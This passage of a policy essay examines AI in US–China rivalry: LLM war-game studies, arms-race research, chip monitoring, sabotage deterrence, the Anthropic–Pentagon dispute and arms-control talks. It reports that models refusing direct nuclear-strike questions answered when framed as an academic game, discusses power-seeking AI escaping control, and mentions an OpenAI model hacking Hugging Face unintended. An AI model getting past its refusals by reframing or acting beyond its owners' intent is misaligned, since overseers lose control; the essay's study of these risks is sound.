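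Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers were the same for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect a sensible reading of North Korea's position or a stereotype in the training data, and the test can't show which.

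How a model responds to a decision about nuclear use can depend on the language it reasons in and how the decision is framed. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave models a scripted conflict over an invented resource in which only their side had nuclear weapons, so nobody could retaliate. Some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike but played when the decision was framed as a move in an academic game.

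That difference is a reason not to treat these games as forecasts. A model that launches missiles in a game might refuse to recommend a real launch to a general. The games also left out real leaders, who have advisers, rivals at home and a fear of dying. The studies are better evidence about the quality of the models' advice. If two officers asked the same model the same question a minute apart, they could get different recommendations without knowing it.

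### Do arms races lead to wars?

Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre uses, tested whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 he examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

Critics soon objected that many of these wars were parts of the two world wars, which Wallace had split into separate wars between pairs of countries. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such overlapping disputes and measured military build-ups differently. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and ten of the thirteen wars in his data had not followed one. Researchers studying nearly the same history could therefore find a very strong link between build-ups and war or almost none, depending on how they counted disputes and measured build-ups.

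Later work falls in between. From 1997 on, Susan Sample found that build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to become wars before 1945, but not clearly afterwards. Nuclear weapons are a likely reason, as the stability-instability paradox would suggest. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison found that arms races between long-standing rivals made both disputes and wars more likely.

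Even a reliable correlation between arms races and war would not show that arms races cause wars, because states that expect a war have a reason to arm. In a hypothetical group of 100 pairs of rival states, 20 pairs have a bitter territorial dispute. Of those 20, 80 percent arm, and half go to war whether or not they arm. Of the other 80 pairs, 10 percent arm and 5 percent go to war, again whether or not they arm. About 35 percent of the pairs that arm go to war, compared with about 7 percent of those that don't, even though arming causes none of the wars.

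The research is also a poor guide to AI because it measures whole military budgets, of which AI is still a small part, and does not cover software that states use every day.

### The case against racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues argue that an American race with China to build superintelligence, a larger prize than better hacking tools, would carry three risks: China might win, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of the resulting system.

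States have sometimes attacked a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction would start a war over it. They also doubt that China or the United States would bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centers to stop work that looks harmless. They think this could change if a government saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

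The political scientist James Fearon is more skeptical, arguing that countermeasures could make it hard for even a superintelligence to attack nuclear forces successfully. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. This answers Fearon well on the risk of war, because governments respond to what they believe, but it is a weaker reason to expect a race, since governments may not believe in superintelligence at all. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to build it, and worry that American talk of a race could change that.

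The record of calm is least useful for judging the risk of losing control of AI. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This measures opinion, and nobody has a track record of predicting such a thing. But the usual reasons for expecting restraint don't apply here. Hacking has stayed short of war because governments feared war and could call off their operators. If an AI system escaped its government's control, rival governments would have nobody to deter or negotiate with.

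## What could slow the cycle?

Rivals that fear an unwanted war have sometimes agreed to limit the weapons that worry them most. In 1978, American and Soviet diplomats began discussing a ban on weapons that attack satellites. The Soviets repeatedly asked that it cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans replied that the shuttle would never attack anything, but they struggled to find a way to prove it. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, although the two governments agreed to limit long-range missiles in that period.

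Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* traces the difference to two properties of the technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. When they can't, inspectors need close access to catch cheating. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. When it is used everywhere, an inspector who comes to check one weapon also learns about many other things. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated falls into what the paper calls a "dead zone", where catching cheating requires inspections that reveal more than a government will tolerate.

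They tested this on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time. The table gives examples of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognize | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of verification | Warships and aircraft: agreements checked by national intelligence or limited inspections |
| Military version hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Satellites since 1970, drones since 2006, cyber weapons: no agreement on limits |

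Nuclear technology is the most instructive comparison for AI. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so only inspectors on site can tell what it is doing. States accepted inspectors because a nuclear plant is isolated from the rest of the armed forces and economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but not from other industries. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

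Military uses of AI are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and hard to inspect without exposing secrets. The same trained model can plan a delivery route or an air raid, and its owner can switch it from one to the other by typing a different request. An inspector who saw only the computers would learn nothing about these requests, but reading them would reveal the targets the armed forces were studying, their supply shortages and their suppliers' trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect these problems to obstruct controls on military AI even after governments understand the technology better.

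That forecast is an extrapolation, because AI is not among the 24 technologies studied. The list also excludes technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons. The dead zone contains only five cases, and technologies can move into or out of it. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American negotiators stopped demanding inspections. Some forms of military AI, such as a drone built around its targeting software, might also become easier to recognize, even if general-purpose models never do.

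### The case that arms control misunderstands AI

A harsher verdict comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group that has long been skeptical of arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and treaties can cap. They see AI as a general capability, and the competition over it as a contest between industries for chips, factories, electricity and skilled people. (The section that contains this argument was largely written by Claude from a conversation with one of the two, as they disclose.)

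Dodge and Hochberg also argue that a treaty would bind only one side, because American courts would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own members ignore it. They say that cheating while others slowed down would help China catch up in leading models and hardware, where it trails. As precedents, they cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. One example of Soviet noncompliance is the secret germ weapons program, which expanded as Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

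International cooperation could even spread the technology. Countries gained knowledge and trained staff through Atoms for Peace, the American nuclear cooperation program that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, and some of both ended up in weapons programs. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, software, cloud computing and talent for as long as it can.

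Dodge and Hochberg's objection to counting and capping AI is strong, and Vaynman and Volpe reach much the same conclusion without assuming that China would cheat. But Dodge and Hochberg's alternative does nothing to slow the cycle, and a rival that they cut off has every reason to respond. Their argument also has little bearing on agreements that restrict how each side uses its capabilities without limiting the capabilities themselves. Vaynman and Volpe recommend exploring such agreements, but note that a state learns of a violation only after the damage is done.

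### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies, though ordinary espionage remained acceptable. The pledge required no inspectors, since each country could watch its own networks, and the United States had shown it might punish violations. It had indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in 2014 and threatened sanctions before Xi's visit.

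The security company FireEye found that Chinese commercial hacking began to fall steeply in mid-2014, about a year before the pledge. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and may have wanted to stop officers from hacking for private profit. The pledge may therefore have confirmed a change already under way. By late 2018, a senior NSA official had said that China had gone well beyond the pledge's limits, and American prosecutors had charged two hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security with a long campaign of commercial theft. The reduction had lasted a few years, during which some of the work probably moved from the army to more careful hackers.

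AI makes such a pledge harder to apply because the pledge depends on why a state steals. A government that stole the trained parameters of an American company's best model would gain both a commercial product and an intelligence tool, so it could truthfully say that national security was one of its reasons.

### Rules for ships, and rules for hackers

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement has a better record. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It did not limit which ships either navy could build or sail. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

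Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't stop. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The agreement survived the collapse of détente. It worked well for an agreement without inspectors, because a captain could see which ship had come too close and what flag it was flying.

Hackers are harder to identify than naval ships. If an AI agent disrupts a port's computers, the victim may need weeks to find out who sent it, and may never learn whether anyone ordered the disruption. The naval agreement also depended on both sides wanting fewer accidents. The United States and China agreed on similar rules for ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015, yet in October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over the previous two years, more than in the decade before that. A side that uses risky behavior to push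 the other away will treat a rule against it as a concession.

The closest AI equivalent to the naval rules would be a ban on AI-enabled attacks against nuclear command systems. Each state would order its hackers and their AI agents to stay out of the networks that control other states' nuclear weapons, and would look for intruders in its own. Such a ban would cover the intrusions most likely to cause a catastrophe while letting states keep most of the espionage they value. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons is a related precedent, but it concerns how a state uses AI in its own nuclear decisions, not how it uses AI against a rival.

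The main difficulty is drawing the boundary, because some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An agent can avoid a network only if the agent's operators know what the network is for. The safest way to tell them would be to give the rival a list of nuclear systems, which would also be a list of targets if the agreement broke down. This is Vaynman and Volpe's disclosure problem in another form. States could reduce it by separating their nuclear systems from conventional ones, so that a rival could more easily avoid the nuclear systems without seeing how they work.

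Even an imperfect ban on hacking nuclear command and warning systems could help by changing what governments tell their own hackers to do. An intelligence chief who might otherwise approve an intrusion into a warning network as routine would have to ask a president to break a promise. The ban would do less to restrain a government that wants to be able to disarm its rival, as Lieber and Press recommend for the United States, because interfering with nuclear command would be part of a disarming attack.

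### Could chips play the part of uranium?

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent of uranium. Advocates of controls on computing power reply that advanced chips come close. Companies need tens of thousands of them to train a frontier model, only a handful of firms can make them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike trained models, which anyone can copy.

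States can use this bottleneck to deny chips to a rival, as the United States has done to China since 2022, or rivals can agree to monitor each other's use of chips. Denial may slow the rival's progress, but it is also a step in the action-reaction cycle, to which China responded with restrictions on metals and rare earths.

Buyers also find ways around supply restrictions. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. A Reuters review that Dodge and Hochberg cite found at least 11 Chinese organizations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services, without importing them. Dodge and Hochberg estimate that the Western advantage in these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think stricter enforcement could achieve the longer figure.

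Evidence of chip smuggling weakens the case for a treaty more than the case for denying chips to a rival. If a tenth of the chips get through, denial still makes the rival's progress slower and more expensive. A treaty partner needs tighter control than that, because the smuggled tenth might be enough for a secret project.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out how monitoring might work. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would check snapshots from a sample of chips against the developer's record of the training. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward so that none disappeared.

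Sampling makes this more practical than it sounds. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 1 percent of them for a forbidden training run. The chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of those is

1 − 0.99^n

With 300 chips, it is about 95 percent. But sampling cannot find a chip that is missing from the register, so the scheme depends on how well governments track chips. Millions of advanced chips are already in use, and nobody has a complete list of where they are.

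An agreement that limited all large training runs, whatever their purpose, would avoid having to tell military AI from civilian AI. But it would restrict both, so governments that expect AI to make their economies richer would have to give up some of that wealth. It would also do little about existing models, which an army can run on far fewer chips than it took to train them.

A fixed limit would also become less effective each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a model that once needed 64,000 chips would need only 1,000, and inspectors looking for large data centers might miss important projects. The amount of uranium a bomb needs changes much more slowly. Horowitz and Kahn are therefore right to doubt that chips can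 be a lasting basis for control. Monitoring chips could still give rivals some warning of the largest projects, which for now need enormous data centers.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some strategists would rather rely on threats than on agreements. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Rivals could start with covert hacking to ruin training runs and, if that failed, go as far as bombing data centers. They argue that something like this already exists, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. They recommend making the steps of escalation clear and building data centers away from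 cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Sabotage has had limited success before. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges and delayed the enrichment program, but Iran replaced them and continued. Fifteen years later, Israel and the United States bombed the same program. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and nobody has tried to stop a major project in a nuclear-armed country this way.

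AI policy analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work. A government can hardly overlook a nuclear strike on its territory, but a bid for superintelligence has no such unmistakable moment, and a rival might not recognize it until too late. The attacker also has a harder task than in nuclear deterrence, because sabotage has to succeed before the project does, while nuclear retaliation would be terrible enough to deter even if it came afterwards.

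The threat could also lead to attacks on ordinary projects. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Intelligence analysts would recognize a real bid 80 percent of the time, but would also raise the alarm in 10 percent of the years without a bid. Only about 30 percent of their alarms would be correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a company training an ordinary commercial model.

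Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, raised the related concern that such a regime would be unstable. Each state would try to protect or hide its own projects, and its rivals would feel pressure to strike while they still could.

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have answered that deterrence has never required perfect information or precise red lines. The Cold War supports them on that point, since neither superpower knew exactly what would provoke the other. But the superpowers had several close calls, and they didn't have to interpret routine, small-scale nuclear attacks. Hackers, by contrast, already enter AI companies' networks for ordinary espionage. A state that relied on threats of sabotage would have to make its rival understand which intrusions were warnings and which were routine.

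### When a supplier refuses

Companies that make AI models can restrict how armed forces use them. States had little need to worry about such restrictions when they built weapons in their own arsenals. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far a company can restrict military use of its models.

When Anthropic refused to let its models be used in autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, officials threatened to compel it under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. The company still refused, and on February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to remove them.

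The government soon had trouble carrying out the removal. The United States attacked Iran the next day, and the Maven targeting system reportedly still used Claude during the war. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California blocked much of the government's action while the case continued. By April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The government considered it too useful to give up, even though it had tried to punish the company for its limits.

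This was a success for Anthropic in that the government came back, but it did little to slow competition between states. The company's two refusals don't cover hacking foreign networks, so the NSA could respect both and still use Mythos against China. A customer can also easily find another supplier. On the night of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and said the agreement had similar limits on surveillance and the use of force. Earlier, when Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, other companies took over the work.

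Refusal also does little to reassure a rival. Chinese officers can't check what Anthropic's contracts allow, and in this case they could see that the US government had tried to punish the company for setting limits. They also can't expect a Chinese company to refuse the PLA as openly. Supplier restraint may matter most at release, when a company decides who gets a new ability first. Anthropic gave Mythos to software makers before the public, so defenders had time to repair flaws in programs that people use in every country, including China.

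### Making attacks pay less

A state can also unilaterally make itself a less attractive target. Patching flaws, replacing old equipment and keeping backups reduce what an intruder gains. Healey and Snyder find that cyberspace lacks a limit on easy gains, which better defenses could provide.

In the invented example from earlier, a cyber operation brought in information worth 1 unit, cost 0.1 to run and carried an expected penalty of 0.1, so it was worthwhile if it succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. A calculating government would stop if defenders pushed the success rate below that. But AI also makes attacks cheaper. If agents cut the running cost to 0.01, the operation is worthwhile at any success rate above 11 percent, so defenders have to push the rate down to little more than half the earlier threshold to discourage it.

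Hardening is the safest of these measures because it is much less likely than most military preparations to frighten a rival. Unlike the missile defenses that worried McNamara, software repairs at hospitals and power companies don't threaten anyone's ability to retaliate. Reporting flaws to the software's maintainers is even more reassuring because rivals get the patches too.

Nuclear command systems also need hardening. A government that can still trust its warning network after finding an intruder in it is under less pressure to fire its missiles early. Separate backup sensors, communications that don't share software with the main system, and more time to decide would all help, whether or not a rival does the same.

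The main objection to hardening computer systems is that defenders are slow to fix the flaws AI finds. A small water company, for example, may have no one to install a patch. Hardening also offers no protection against many uses of AI, such as finding mobile missile launchers or choosing targets for bombers. It may reduce the rewards of hacking without slowing the rest of the competition.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

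The United States and China resumed formal talks on AI in 2026. When Xi visited the White House in September, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

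On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

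An incident channel could help if an AI agent did something its owners never intended, as OpenAI's model did when it hacked Hugging Face. But a government caught in a deliberate attack would also want to call it an accident. Suppose a victim thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an intrusion was accidental, and that half of all deliberate attackers would claim theirs was. That claim alone raises the estimate only to about 18 percent. If the sender also hands over the agent's records, and only 1 in 20 deliberate attackers could produce convincing fakes, the estimate rises to about 69 percent. The channel will therefore be most useful if the two governments agree in advance what evidence to send and are willing to reveal that much about their systems.

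Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

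Taken literally, this goes well beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" can mean very little, since it could describe an officer who approves a list of targets after reading it for a few minutes. Neither government could easily check the other's compliance, because a missile's flight doesn't show how long anyone spent considering its target.

The competition over chips continued during the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported the day after the summit that analysts saw new American restrictions on AI chips as a test of the improved relationship. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

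### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, governments at the United Nations have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to begin them at a conference in Geneva in November.

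ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN conference on AI weapons ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The agreement contained no commitment to binding rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia. Activists also blamed the United States, which, like Russia, wants fewer restrictions on developing such weapons.

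A treaty would face the problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe even if every state signed it. A drone that needs its pilot's approval to attack may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. Radio jamming in Ukraine already gives both armies a strong reason to let drones attack without approval.

Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the consensus forum. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel landmines did this in 1997 after progress in the same UN forum stalled. Most of the world joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty still made landmines less acceptable and reduced their use. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.
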